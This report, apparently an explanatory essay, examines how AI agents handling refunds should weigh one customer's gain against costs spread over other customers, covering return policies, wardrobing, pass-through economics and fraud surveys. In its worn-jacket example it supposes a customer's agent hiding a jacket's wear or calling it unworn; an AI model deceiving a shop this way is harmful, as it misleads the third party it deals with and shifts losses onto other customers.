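# How AI agents should weigh one customer's request against costs spread across other customers

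## Lenient policies and the agents that now use them

Many companies give customers more than the law requires. A shop takes back a coat because the buyer no longer likes the colour, or a hotel waives the bill for a guest who slept badly. A goodwill policy is a promise or habit of this kind, usually involving no-questions returns, satisfaction guarantees or discretionary credits. Some customers use these policies to recover money on things they have already benefited from. The company bears the loss first and may then recover part of it from its other customers.

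By late 2026 both sides of these exchanges were using AI agents, programs built on language models that can hold a conversation and take actions such as filing a return or issuing a refund. An agent acting for one person can therefore affect many others, each very slightly. How much those small losses should count is partly a question about shops and prices, and partly one for moral philosophy and agency law, the law on people who act on behalf of others.

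### What companies promise

L.L.Bean, an outdoor-clothing retailer based in Maine, has one of the better-known return policies. Under its *Our Guarantee*, a customer who is "not 100% satisfied" with a product may return it within one year for a refund. The company accepts some wear but refuses items that are damaged by pets, look heavily worn or are near the end of their practical use. It also refuses returns made for personal reasons unrelated to the product and, on rare occasions, returns from customers who have habitually abused the policy. The company says it makes these exceptions to "protect all our customers".

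Hotels make similar promises about service. Hampton Inn, a mid-priced American chain, introduced a satisfaction guarantee in 1989. *100% satisfaction guarantees at hotels*, an article on the travel website The Points Guy, quotes it as "If you're not 100% satisfied, we don't expect you to pay." In a press release for the guarantee's 25th anniversary, Hampton Hotels (2014) listed some of the reasons guests had given for invoking it, including missed wake-up calls, bedding that was too soft and an unmilked cow mooing late at night. The chain had given millions of dollars' worth of free nights under the guarantee. Hilton, the parent company, now promises that staff will "Make It Right. Guaranteed." without specifying the remedy. Both versions promise service recovery, which is what a company does to put things right after a failure, such as apologising or giving a refund or compensation. The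 company also benefits, because a guest who complains at the desk tells the manager what to fix.

DoorDash, a delivery company, promises much less. Under its *Consumer Terms and Conditions* for the United States, the company has "no obligation to provide refunds or credits but may grant them gratuitously". A customer can learn how generous DoorDash is in practice only by asking. Customers' legal rights also vary by country. For goods from DoorDash's own DashMart stores in Australia, the company acknowledges consumer guarantees that it cannot exclude, and a customer who reports a missing order may claim a refund or credit.

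### From valid claims to fraud

Requests under such policies range from acceptable to criminal, depending mostly on whether the customer's account is true, if not, whether the customer knows it is false, and whether the company meant the policy to cover the case.

A claim is valid if the customer states the facts correctly and those facts meet the policy's conditions. The conditions of a satisfaction guarantee are easy to meet, since the main one is that the customer is dissatisfied. The Hampton guest who disliked the soft bedding had a valid claim even if the mattress was exactly as its maker intended.

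If the guest had reported the mattress as defective, the claim would have been unfounded, meaning that it had no factual basis by professional, legal and industry standards, whatever the guest believed. This definition comes from Joosten and Horváth (2025). Their paper, *Unfounded Versus Dishonest Complaints*, examines 226 case files from a Dutch arbitration body that handles disputes over kitchens, floors and furniture. In each case, an industry expert assessed the complaint and a three-member committee then ruled on it. One customer complained of light and dark patches in a carpet. The expert identified them as shading, which is normal in some good carpets and appears when footsteps flatten the pile. Another customer had ordered a couch online without trying it and mistook its intended softness for poor quality. The researchers estimate that about half of the unfounded complaints in the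 files were honest mistakes like these.

A loophole lets a customer do something that a policy's wording allows but the company meant the policy to prevent. A customer who uses one isn't mistaken about the goods. Until February 2018, L.L.Bean's guarantee had no time limit. On the day the company announced the change, Kaylynne Roy brought in four-year-old slippers with holes in the toes and left with a new pair, as she told a reporter in MPR News' *L.L. Bean gives the boot to its ‘no-questions-asked’ return policy* (2018). In *A Letter to Our Customers*, executive chairman Shawn Gorman explained the new limit by pointing to people who treated the guarantee as "a lifetime product replacement program" and others who wanted refunds on goods from yard sales. Roy could fairly reply that she had relied on what the published guarantee said. Nothing in her account suggests that she misled anyone,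 so the disagreement is entirely about what the guarantee was for.

Vague wording makes that kind of disagreement common. Amazon accepts returns of items in "unused condition", which does not settle whether a product tried once counts as used. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that decide returns for a retailer, using 400 scenarios built around unclear clauses in Amazon's policy. The four AI models tested all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. Human annotators who judged which outcomes were plausible in ten of the underlying tasks also disagreed substantially, so the disagreement comes at least partly from the policy's wording. The term "loophole" fits better where the company's purpose is clear but the wording fails to secure it, and a customer who picks the more favourable of two defensible readings has not necessarily found one.

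Some customers exaggerate a real problem. In the Dutch files, one buyer described the frame of a custom-made armchair as "seriously damaged", but the expert found only a few loose screws. Another wanted an entire tiled floor replaced because a very large number of tiles sounded hollow, but the expert found only one. Joosten and Horváth could not tell whether such people were lying, since someone who is upset about a floor may honestly hear hollow tiles all over it. A customer who exaggerates on purpose is making a dishonest claim, which is one that deliberately misleads the company for personal gain.

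Wardrobing is buying an item, using it for its intended purpose and returning it for a refund as if unused, even if nothing is wrong with it. The customer need not lie aloud, since tucking the tags back into a dress before returning it also gives the shop a false impression. Whether returning used goods counts as wardrobing depends largely on the shop's policy. A customer disappointed by a pair of boots after a month of walks can legitimately return them to L.L.Bean, but returning them to a shop that accepts only unworn goods would be wardrobing if the customer concealed the walks. MPR News also carried an account from David Kuhns, a Maine resident who had watched a couple return a canoe, paddles, life jackets, a tent and sleeping bags. He considered this abuse. If the gear had really disappointed the couple, they had a claim under the old guarantee, but a clerk had little way of finding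 out whether it had.

The most extreme case is outright fraud, where the customer invents or creates the grounds for the claim. Joosten and Horváth retell a Reddit story about a man who wiped his hard drive with a large magnet a week before the warranty ended and reported that it had mysteriously died. Wardrobing may also legally count as fraud, but the wardrober misstates an item's condition, whereas this man created the fault he complained of. Even a claim that looks like fraud can turn out to be a mistake. In one of the Dutch files, a customer claimed that a glass coffee table had cracked "spontaneously" after six years of use. The experts found signs of external pressure, such as a person sitting on it, and thought claims of this type were most likely dishonest, but they allowed that a cleaner might have cracked the glass and never told the owner.

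An opportunistic claim takes advantage of a policy beyond its purpose, with or without a lie, so the term covers both wardrobing and the deliberate use of a loophole. Even a true complaint can be opportunistic. The researchers imagine a European customer whose new device arrives without the American plug that the seller promised. The customer has no use for the plug and complains only because the same device is cheaper elsewhere. The researchers think the seller should try not to honour such a claim, although the law may require it to. They are more lenient about honest mistakes, where the company owes nothing but could still offer a compromise.

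### Whom the agent acts for

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a refund dispute, an AI agent can hold either of two positions, each with a different principal.

The customer's agent is an AI assistant acting for the person who makes the claim, its principal. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, has an agent called Fo process her returns to the online marketplaces Poshmark and Etsy, according to CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (November 2026). Fo got back $250 that she would once have let go because returning things was annoying. The hassle cost, which is the time and effort a customer must spend to make a claim, had been high enough to deter her. Another agent, Grok Bot, phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot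 Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026).

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab are designing an agent of this type on the principle that it should be "loyal by design". Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* gives the example of a dishwasher that smells musty and dries badly. The agent reports the problem to the manufacturer, checks the return policy and, when the suggested cleaning procedure fails, arranges a full refund and a pickup. The designers rate returns among the most complex tasks on their list because the agent has to apply conditions and coordinate with the retailer and the delivery company. Loyalty raises no moral difficulty in the dishwasher case, since the machine is faulty and the retailer's policy covers it.

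The company's agent is an AI system that answers customers and decides their claims on behalf of the company, which is its principal. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, added such agents to its customer-service product on 30 November 2026. These agents can often do more than approve or refuse a claim. In the simulations by Borkakoty and colleagues, the agent could grant a full or partial refund, pay in gift credit, send a replacement, refuse, or pass the case to a human. The customer is the agent's user but not its principal, and an answer that delights the customer may cost the company money.

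Everyone else the agent's actions affect is a third party. For the customer's agent, that includes the company, its staff and, on a marketplace such as Etsy, the individual seller. For the company's agent, it includes the customer making the request. The company's other customers are third parties to both agents and take part in neither conversation. By protecting the company, its agent also gives them some protection, because a company that overpays on bad claims may have to raise prices and lose business. This protection is only partial, since the company may keep whatever it saves. The customer's agent has hardly any such reason to consider them.

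### The worn jacket

This report uses an invented example from here on. A shop has 100,000 customers and accepts returns of unworn items within 60 days. One customer buys a jacket for $120, wears it to one event and, before the 60 days are up, asks an AI agent to get a full refund. The shop could resell the worn jacket for $50, so refunding the customer would leave it $70 worse off than if the customer had kept the jacket.

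The policy does not cover this return, but the customer's instruction doesn't specify how the agent should request it. The agent could honestly tell the shop that the customer wore the jacket once and ask for an exception as a matter of goodwill, which the shop could refuse. If the agent instead submitted the standard return form without mentioning the event, or claimed that the jacket was unworn, the return would be wardrobing and the agent itself would be misleading the shop.

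The agent's honesty and the refund's cost are separate issues. Many people would object to lying to the shop even if the lie cost nobody anything. And if the agent is candid and a generous clerk agrees to the refund, someone still loses the $70. The owners may absorb it, or some of it may reach other customers through higher prices or worse terms. The share of a company's loss that reaches customers this way is called pass-through. Customers bear it as a diffuse cost, a loss divided among so many people that each one's share is too small to notice. Even if the entire $70 were spread evenly over the shop's customers, each would lose less than a tenth of a cent.

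The customer who wants the refund would gain a sum most people would notice, and is the only one of the 100,000 instructing the agent. How much weight should the agent give to the others, who would each lose a fraction of a cent?

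## How one customer's refund becomes a cost to other customers

The shop can respond to the $70 loss on the worn jacket by accepting a lower profit, raising its prices or making its return policy less generous. Other customers are unaffected as long as it accepts the lower profit.

Otherwise, the average cost to each of them depends on four quantities:

*added cost per customer = pass-through × number of exploitative claims × loss per claim ÷ number of customers*

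The formula counts only exploitative claims, meaning dishonest or opportunistic ones, and leaves out valid claims and honest mistakes. At full pass-through, one jacket claim costs each of the 100,000 customers $70 ÷ 100,000, or 0.07 cents. If the shop gets 5,000 such claims in a year, whether from people acting separately or through one shared AI assistant, it loses $350,000 and each customer's share is $3.50. At half pass-through, each customer pays 0.035 cents for one claim and $1.75 for all 5,000.

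The loss per claim can be much higher than $70. *How much do online consumers really value free product returns* (2017) cites a 2006 estimate that goods sold to liquidators and outlet stores often fetch only 10–20% of their original price. At that rate the shop would get $12 to $24 for the $120 jacket and lose $96 to $108. The shop also pays to process the return. *Tiered Refunds and Restoration for Seasonal Products*, by Zhong, Shen and Ceryan, puts that cost at around $27 for a $100 online order.

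The loss can also be less than $70. That figure comes from comparing the refund with a sale in which the customer keeps the jacket, but someone who only wanted to borrow a jacket might not have bought one without the right to return it. If the shop had plenty in stock, had paid $60 for each jacket and resold the worn one for $50, it would have lost $10 plus handling.

A shop won't change its prices over one jacket, because retailers set prices partly on how much they expect to lose to bad claims, and one more claim barely changes that expectation. The 0.07 cents is one claim's share of a total that may influence prices, and few customers would pay exactly that amount. A price rise costs the most for people who buy the most, while a stricter return policy mainly affects people who return things.

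### How the cost reaches other customers

The shop's simplest response is to charge more. If its customers buy 700,000 items a year, an extra 50 cents on each would recover the $350,000, provided nobody bought less as a result. Customers couldn't tell what the extra 50 cents was for.

A shop can instead shorten its return period or attach more conditions. L.L.Bean did this in 2018, so a customer who became dissatisfied with a coat after thirteen months could no longer count on a refund, even if the complaint was honest. RetailWire reported that in a survey of around 600 retail professionals by Loop, a company that manages returns, 47% said they had tightened their policies in response to fraud or abuse. The law limits how far some shops can go. In the European Union, for example, customers can return online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

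Fees put the cost on customers who return things. The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) found that 72% of the large American merchants in its survey charged for at least some return options. The federation is the main trade association for American retailers, and Happy Returns handles returns for online shops. Among merchants that charged, 40% ranked the cost of processing returns among their top two reasons, 40% ranked the cost of shipping, and 29% ranked fraud. Many of these fees would probably exist even if every customer were honest.

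Refunds may also take longer. Retailers often pay refunds before they inspect the returned items, according to Total Retail's *How Can Retailers Quell the $101B Storm of Returns Fraud and Abuse*, a trade-press opinion piece that advises them to inspect first. If the jacket shop did so, it might notice the wear, but honest customers would have to wait for the inspection too.

A shop that has seen many worn jackets may also start to doubt customers who are telling the truth. Appriss Retail's *The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* (2026) argues that blanket rules, such as limits on returns without a receipt, often catch a shop's best customers because they buy more. Appriss has an interest in this argument, since it sells software that assesses customers individually, but the concern is plausible. If the shop wrongly refuses an honest customer's refund, that customer bears the whole $120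 loss alone.

Customers can lose more from a shop's precautions than the shop originally lost. Suppose new checks add 15 minutes to each of 20,000 honest returns. Customers lose 5,000 hours, and the shop gains none of that time. If the formula includes such losses, pass-through can exceed 100%.

### Why companies stay lenient

Companies put up with some abuse because generous policies help them sell. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers, which had 11,662 subjects in total according to ZME Science. Overall, lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns.

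The effect depended on what the policy was lenient about. Refunding more of the price and making returns easier increased purchases. Covering more items, such as goods on sale, increased returns. Longer deadlines and refunds in cash rather than store credit were associated with fewer returns.

In Magelssen (2016), *Study examines return policy effect on consumer behavior*, a university press release, Freling suggests that people grow more attached to things the longer they have them. A shop that shortens its return deadline to stop abuse might therefore get more returns, although this may not apply to a guarantee with no deadline, such as L.L.Bean's old one.

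This doesn't prove that leniency is profitable. The meta-analysis compares the sizes of two statistical effects, but profit also depends on how much a shop earns on each extra sale and loses on each extra return. A shop with thin margins and expensive shipping could sell more and still make less money.

Later studies also suggest that strict return policies put customers off. Karl, Vornberger and Asdecker (2022), in *Return Policy Leniency Impacting Customers' Purchase Intention*, asked 197 people, almost all from Germany, to imagine buying from an online fashion shop. The strictest policy charged for shipping both ways, required immediate payment and allowed 14 days for returns. The most lenient offered free shipping both ways, 30 days to pay and 100 days for returns. Intention to buy rose strongly with leniency, though the purchases were hypothetical. Gäthke, Gelbrich and Chen, in *A Cross-National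 Service Strategy to Manage Product Returns*, found that difficult return procedures made American and Chinese customers less willing to buy from the same retailer again, and did not reduce returns in China.

Taking back a product that works perfectly can also make economic sense. *Partial Refunds or Money-Back Guarantees* (Chu, Gerstner and Hess, 1998) describes an earlier model in which full refunds pay off if the retailer can get more for an unwanted item than the customer could. If a customer dislikes a coat and could sell it for only $30, while the shop could sell it for $90, a return saves the $60 difference. The shop can charge a higher initial price because the customer takes less risk.

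### The best refund when some customers exploit it

Chu and colleagues' own model adds customers who order a product, use it for a while and send it back even though it suits them. The seller sets a price and a refund. Customers then decide whether to order, and those who do try the product and decide whether to keep it. The seller cannot tell an honest return from an opportunistic one, so the same refund applies to both. The model uses the following quantities:

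- *m* is the probability that the product suits a customer.
- *v* is what the product is worth to a particular customer if it suits them. Values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, *V*. A product that doesn't suit the customer is worth nothing to them.
- *t* is the share of that value the customer can get during the trial. It is high for a wedding gown and low for a film with a five-minute free preview.
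- *R* is what a return costs the customer in time, effort and postage.
- *S* is what the seller can get for the returned item.

The model is easiest to solve backward, starting with the customer's decision to keep or return the product. If the product doesn't suit them, they return it when the refund is greater than *R*. If it does suit them, they have already had *tv* worth of use, and can either keep the remaining value, (1 − *t*)*v*, or take the refund minus *R*. Among these customers, those who value the product least take the refund, and their returns are the opportunistic ones.

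Someone who plans to return the product in any case expects *mtv* worth of use from it. They give up *R* and *F*, the part of the price that the seller does not refund, so they order if *mtv* is at least *F* + *R*.

The seller takes all this into account. Every order brings in at least *F* + *S*, because even a customer who returns the product pays *F* and sends back something worth *S*. A customer who keeps it saves the seller the refund, *G*, but the seller no longer has the item to resell, so the extra gain is *G* − *S*. Choosing *F* and *G* to maximise total profit gives:

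*F* = (*mtV* − *S* − *R*) ÷ 2

*G* = ((1 − *t*)*V* + *S* + *R*) ÷ 2

The price is *F* + *G*. A partial refund is more profitable than a full one when *F* is above zero, which requires *mtV* to be greater than *S* + *R*. This is most likely for products that usually suit people, give much of their value in a short time and are hard to resell.

The table shows the results when *V* is $200, *m* is 80%, *S* is $50 and *R* is $10. These numbers are invented, and its percentages are of all potential customers.

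| | Full refund, *t* = 50% | Partial refund, *t* = 50% | Partial refund, *t* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $80 | $90 | $88 |
| Refund | $80 | $80 | $70 |
| Non-refundable part | $0 | $10 | $18 |
| Keep the product | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Return it because it doesn't suit them | 17.5% | 15% | 14% |
| Return it although it suits them | 46% | 36% | 37% |

Switching from a full to a partial refund raises the price by $10. Chu and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect a seller with a worse refund policy to charge less. They explain that under a full refund, raising the price also raises the refund, which leads to more opportunistic returns. Refunding only part of the price reduces that temptation and lets the seller charge more.

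In the last column, short-term use becomes more rewarding, which makes exploiting the return policy more tempting. The price drops by $2, which slightly benefits people who keep what they buy, but an honest customer whom the product doesn't suit now loses $18 instead of $10, on top of the trouble of returning it. Abuse therefore does not always raise prices, and its cost may fall mostly on a minority of honest customers.

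The model is too simple to predict what a real shop would do. Every customer in it is willing to exploit the policy, which is why the opportunistic returns in the table are so high. The product also costs nothing to make, so the seller earns something even on an item that comes back. Chu and colleagues argue that production costs don't matter because the seller has already paid them, but that is less convincing for a shop that could order fewer jackets. They did find partial refunds in practice. Of 20 mail-order computer dealers, 12 kept 10–20% of the price as a restocking fee, and only two of 27 clothing catalogues refunded both the original shipping charge and the cost of sending the item back.

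Shang, Ghosh and Galbreth (2017), in *Optimal Retail Return Policies with Wardrobing*, let the number of potential wardrobers vary. An increase in wardrobing reduces profits most when wardrobing is rare. If it is already very common and wardrobers benefit greatly from it, the retailer can set prices and refunds so that a further increase raises profits, probably because wardrobers are then paying enough to make the shop a successful rental business. The formula at the start of this section leaves out this effect because it multiplies every claim by the same loss. Aktürk and Ketzenberg add outright fraud and find that it interacts with opportunism, changing the best price and refund, so a shop that planned only for wardrobers would get both wrong.

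### What the industry estimates

The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns projected that Americans would return $849.9 billion of goods in 2025, or 15.8% of retail sales, and put the fraudulent share of returns at 9%. Both percentages are based on estimates from 358 e-commerce professionals at merchants with at least $500 million in revenue, surveyed in August and September 2025. The fraud figure is an average among merchants that track such incidents. Respondents were told to leave out wardrobing, so the worn jacket would not count towards the 9%.

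Appriss Retail estimates returns for the same year at $706 billion. It classes only 2% of them ($14 billion) as fraud and another 12% ($86 billion) as abuse. It used transactions linked to 250 million customer identifiers at the retailers it works for, a survey of 1,020 consumers and published industry figures, some of them from the federation. Transaction records are better evidence than executives' guesses, but Appriss still had to decide which customers were abusing a policy. It defines abuse as "excessive but legitimate returns", so some of the $86 billion may come from people who broke no rule.

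A year earlier, Appriss Retail and the consultancy Deloitte had estimated that 15.14% of returns in 2024 were fraudulent, at a cost of $103 billion. That estimate combined surveys of 150 retail executives and 1,000 consumers with census data, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Fraudulent returns cost retailers $103 billion in 2024*. The 2025 total for fraud and abuse combined is almost the same, at $100 billion. Appriss probably now defines fraud much more narrowly, since it seems unlikely that fraud fell by more than four-fifths in a year while abuse rose to make up the difference.

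These sums are also not the same as losses. The $849.9 billion is the value of the goods customers send back, and shops can resell many of them. Appriss Retail nevertheless announced its 2026 report with a figure of $796 billion "lost to returns and shrink", which is the value of every return plus $90 billion of shrink, mainly stock lost to theft and errors.

All three organisations have reasons to prefer large numbers, because the federation speaks for retailers, while Happy Returns and Appriss sell services meant to reduce the problem. In December 2023 the federation also had to correct a report that wrongly blamed organised crime for nearly half of retailers' inventory losses, as D'Innocenzio (2023) reported in *Retail group forced to correct 'inaccurate' report claiming organized retail crime accounts*. The 9% may still be right, but these are reasons to treat it as a rough estimate.

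Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate. If 15.8% of sales are returned and 9% of those returns are fraudulent, fraudulent returns equal about 1.4% of sales. If retailers recovered nothing from the goods and passed on the entire loss, a household that spends $10,000 a year in shops would pay about $142 a year. Using Appriss's $14 billion figure for fraud and the same total for retail sales, the household would pay about $26. Neither estimate includes wardrobing or the cost of handling returns.

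### Who ends up paying

The evidence on pass-through is weaker still. WSB-TV's *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* (2026), reported from a Happy Returns warehouse, warns of higher prices and stricter policies but does not measure either. The two industry reports for 2025 don't estimate what share of the losses reaches prices. The full and half pass-through in the jacket example are therefore assumptions.

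In textbook models, competing firms with constant costs per item pass on to customers all of a cost that affects every firm equally, while a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half. Both results apply to costs that grow with the number of items sold. If wardrobing is about equally common at every clothing shop, customers probably pay for most of it in the long run. A shop that attracts more than its share of wardrobers because its policy is unusually generous will find it harder to raise prices without losing customers to its rivals.

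The shop's owners bear most of any cost it cannot pass on to customers. A large public company may have many owners, many of whom may hold shares only through a pension fund, so each owner's loss could be as small as each customer's. An independent shop may have one owner, who would clearly notice the cost of 5,000 worn jackets. On a marketplace such as Etsy, a single refund can cost an individual seller a day's earnings.

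A refund can cost other customers money without being unfair to them. People who never return anything help pay for everyone else's valid returns, and this probably costs them more than abuse does. Appriss estimates that processing returns costs retailers $212 billion a year. Fraud and abuse account for about 14% of returns, so if all returns cost the same share of their value to process, ordinary returns account for around $180 billion of that. In exchange, all customers can return things too. Someone who uses a guarantee as the company intended is claiming something included in the price, much like a driver who makes an insurance claim after an accident. If an agent hesitated over such a claim to save other customers money, it would be protecting them from a cost they had already agreed to share.

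This argument doesn't apply to the worn jacket. A shop that expects some wardrobing may also build the cost into its prices, but that only passes the loss on to other customers, who get nothing for that part of what they pay.

Some claims help other customers. When a Hampton guest complains about a missed wake-up call and the manager fixes the system, later guests benefit, perhaps by more than the free night cost. Returns can help in the same way. Among retailers whose customers order several sizes and send back the ones that don't fit, 41% told the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns that they had added more sizing information to discourage this. That information should also help other shoppers choose. The benefit depends on the customer telling the truth. If someone wears a jacket to a party and then blames the fit, the shop may change an accurate size chart.

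## How common exploitation is and who does it

Nobody can count exploitative claims directly, because usually only the customer knows whether a claim is honest. A clerk may notice wear on a returned jacket but can't tell whether the buyer planned to return it or misread the policy. Published estimates therefore vary widely. In the Dutch arbitration files, probably between 5% and 18% of complaints were dishonest, while surveys by companies that sell fraud-prevention services find that about half of shoppers abuse return policies. Both figures could be roughly right, because the first is a share of complaints and the second is a share of shoppers.

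### How researchers measure it

Many studies rely on surveys of customers. People who have lied to a shop have good reason to keep quiet about it, so survey figures for outright fraud are probably too low. Customers also can't report mistakes they don't know they have made. Joosten and Horváth imagine someone who chooses a kitchen in a showroom and later complains that it arrived in the wrong colour, when only the lighting is different. In a survey, this customer would sincerely report a faulty product.

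Interviews can make false complaints look more common than they are. Breunissen (2022), in *I beg your pardon?*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, describes a study by Reynolds and Harris (2005), *When service failure is not service failure*. Participants had to acknowledge having made up a service or product failure, and a large majority remembered doing so at least twice in the previous six months. If people had to admit to a false complaint to qualify for the study, this result doesn't show how many customers make them, though Breunissen takes it as a sign that such complaints are commonplace.

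Other researchers ask staff, who have the opposite bias. An employee who accepts that a complaint is valid may seem to be admitting a mistake, so it is safer to blame the customer. Staff may also mistake innocent behaviour for dishonesty. Joosten and Horváth illustrate this kind of mistake with an experiment in which customers deliberately overpaid cashiers. Many cashiers kept the money, and the researchers concluded that those cashiers were dishonest. In 1993 Rabinowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment but had some customers pay too little. Many cashiers didn't notice the underpayment, so some of those who kept the extra money had probably been careless. Staff can also underestimate dishonesty, because they never hear about the lies that fool them.

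Experts who inspect the product can determine whether a complaint is true much more reliably than either party can. Wirtz and McColl-Kennedy had earlier used graduate students as independent judges, but students might not know what a properly reupholstered antique chair should look like. Expert review can't establish what the customer believed, though, and it is slow, expensive and usually happens only after a dispute has become serious.

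Transaction records cover far more customers and don't rely on anyone's honesty. They show purchases, returns, dates and amounts, but usually not whether a customer wore an item before returning it. A customer who returns half of their orders because little fits them will look worse than one who buys, wears and returns a single expensive dress each year. Estimates from these records are therefore likely to overstate abuse among frequent returners and miss it among occasional ones.

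Retailers' estimates of return fraud have changed quickly. *Consumer Perspectives on Interventions to Combat Fraudulent Product Returns*, a British study, quotes National Retail Federation figures in which the fraudulent share of American returns rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 13.7% in 2023. The federation's 2025 figure, which excludes wardrobing, was 9%. Shoppers may have become less honest during the pandemic, but changes in the federation's questions and respondents could also explain much of the movement.

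### What experts found in 226 disputes

The Dutch study is the most careful attempt to separate unfounded claims from dishonest ones. Its 226 files run to about 18,000 pages and contain 601 complaints about quality. Two researchers read every file, including one with 25 years' experience as a judge for the arbitration body. They classed a complaint as unfounded if all the experts agreed. The researchers decided the few cases where the experts disagreed. For example, an industry expert might have found a real defect while the committee rejected the claim only because the customer had missed a deadline.

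In all, 116 files (51%) contained at least one unfounded complaint. The unfounded complaints numbered 217, and the researchers sorted them into three types:

| Type of complaint | Number | Share of unfounded complaints | Share of all complaints | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood characteristic | 111 | 51% | 18% | Typically honest |
| Exaggerated problem | 76 | 35% | 13% | Unclear |
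| Wrongly placed blame | 30 | 14% | 5% | Typically dishonest |
| Founded complaint | 384 | – | 64% | Not assessed |

In Joosten and Horváth's study, 36% of customer complaints were unfounded. They write that most complaints are unfounded, but 51% is the share of files that contained at least one unfounded complaint. The study does support the conclusion that most unfounded complaints are misunderstandings, so a company that treated every unfounded complaint as a lie would be wrong at least half the time.

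If only the 30 cases of wrongly placed blame were dishonest, 5% of all complaints were. If every exaggeration was also a lie, the total is 106, or about 18%. The researchers estimate that 30–49% of unfounded complaints were dishonest. The upper figure matches the 106 cases in the table. Wrongly placed blame accounts for only 14% of unfounded complaints, so the lower figure is right only if just under half of the exaggerations were lies, which would make about 11% of all complaints dishonest.

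The true figure could lie outside this range. Some customers who blamed the manufacturer may have been sincere, like the owner of the glass table whose cleaner might have cracked it. Others may have pretended not to know that couches soften with use. The researchers also didn't look for dishonesty among the founded complaints, although they accept that a customer can exploit a real fault. Counted by customer instead of by complaint, at most 13% placed blame wrongly, because the 30 cases came from at most 30 files.

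The researchers also tested whether people with unfounded complaints seemed greedier by looking for demands for extra money, such as lost earnings or additional costs. They found such demands in 19% of the files with an unfounded complaint and 28% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the view that most of these customers were honest, but it is weak evidence, because someone who wants a free kitchen can ask for a refund without demanding extra money.

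Arbitration probably deters liars, because a customer who has damaged a worktop and blames the manufacturer knows that an expert will inspect it. Joosten and Horváth therefore expect both unfounded and dishonest complaints to be more common among those that customers make only to the company. Arbitration also takes persistence, so few people would go through it for something as small as a free hotel night. On average, the customer and the company had corresponded for about a year before the arbitration, which took another nine months, and the case was worth €6,600.

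Other features of the sample may have raised the share of unfounded complaints. Companies have reason to settle the most obviously valid complaints early, so those may never reach a committee. Buyers can also misjudge the quality of home furnishings much more easily than whether a parcel arrived, because they may not know how carpet, leather or marble normally behaves.

The files also contain no ordinary returns. Someone who buys a jacket, wears it and returns it under a no-questions policy doesn't have to complain, so the 5–18% figure doesn't directly apply to returns. It is best treated as a rough starting point for complaints about quality. The researchers believe theirs is the first study to have experts assess complaints in this way, so there is little to compare it with.

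### What vendor surveys count as abuse

Surveys by companies that sell returns software or fraud prevention give much higher numbers. RetailWire's *Are Retailers To Blame for Return Abuse?* (2025) reports that 49% of more than 4,000 American and British consumers admitted to abusing retailers' policies in the previous 12 months. Forter, which helps online sellers reduce fraud, conducted the survey.

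A Forter employee explained what the company meant by abuse in Total Retail's *How Retailers Can Mitigate Return Policy Abuse*. It includes claiming that a parcel never arrived, which is dishonest if the parcel did arrive. It also includes misusing coupons, buying goods for unauthorised resale and "excessively requesting returns". The article lists several habits that consumers admitted to:

- 21% bought more than they wanted in order to qualify for free shipping, intending to return the extra items.
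- 18% ordered in bulk and used free returns to try things before deciding what to keep.
- 12% opened several accounts with the same retailer to get promotions.

A figure can't show how many shoppers cheat if it combines false claims about missing parcels with opening extra accounts and buying items to avoid a delivery charge, then returning them. A customer who buys and returns a $20 shirt for this reason is opportunistic, since they never wanted the shirt. This costs the shop money, but the customer has told no lie and the shop gets the shirt back unworn. Opening extra accounts may well be dishonest, but it has nothing to do with returns.

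Trying things on at home is even harder to call abuse. For *Uncovering consumers' returning behaviour* (2017), Saarijarvi, Sutinen and Harris interviewed 21 people who regularly bought clothes online. One, Megan, usually ordered slim-fit clothes in two sizes because the smaller one might not fit. Others ordered several colours, or several outfits for one party. Retailers call this bracketing, and many invite it by making returns free. It's expensive for the shop, but a customer who sends back the unworn size is using the policy for something close to its purpose.

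The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns found that 62% of consumers admitted to at least one behaviour that is "costly to retailers or abuses their return policies". Costly behaviour isn't necessarily abusive. The count includes wardrobing (wearing clothes and then returning them) and sending back empty boxes, but also bracketing, so someone who has only ever ordered two sizes of trousers and returned one would be part of the 62%.

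*Most retail shoppers bending rules on product returns* (Retail Customer Experience, 2022) reports a finding by the returns company Narvar that 85% of consumers bend the rules, but also that 35% always follow them. Narvar seems to have reached 85% by adding the 60% who bend rules for convenience to the 25% who deliberately abuse them for money. With the 35% who always follow the rules, the groups total 120%, so they must overlap, and the 60% and 25% can't simply be added. The 60% includes people who received an extra item by mistake and didn't report it. The 25% is more informative because it covers deliberate acts, such as claiming that an item the customer broke had arrived damaged. Using a separate question, Narvar also put wardrobing at 25%.

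Narvar's respondents had all returned an online purchase in the previous six months, so they were not typical of shoppers in general. The survey excluded people who never return anything and therefore have no chance to abuse a return policy.

Loose definitions of fraud can also hide dishonesty in surveys. In Riskified's *We Surveyed 1,000 Consumers About Return Fraud*, 46% of respondents did not identify keeping a package while getting a refund as fraudulent. Some may have been thinking of shops that tell customers to keep cheap items. Others may have a very relaxed idea of fraud, and would answer "no" if a survey asked whether they had committed any, even if they had done this.

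AI has added another ambiguity. SalesTechStar published a press release on newer research by Riskified, which also sells fraud prevention, under the headline *Return Abuse Goes Mainstream as Nearly Half of Consumers Use AI* in return claims. Using AI to write a claim is not abuse in itself, unlike using it to generate a photograph of damage that never happened. Megan Roszak's returns agent would count as AI use even if every item met the seller's conditions. The company's report, *Rewriting the rules on returns*, draws on 2,091 consumers in seven markets who had all bought something online in the previous three months.

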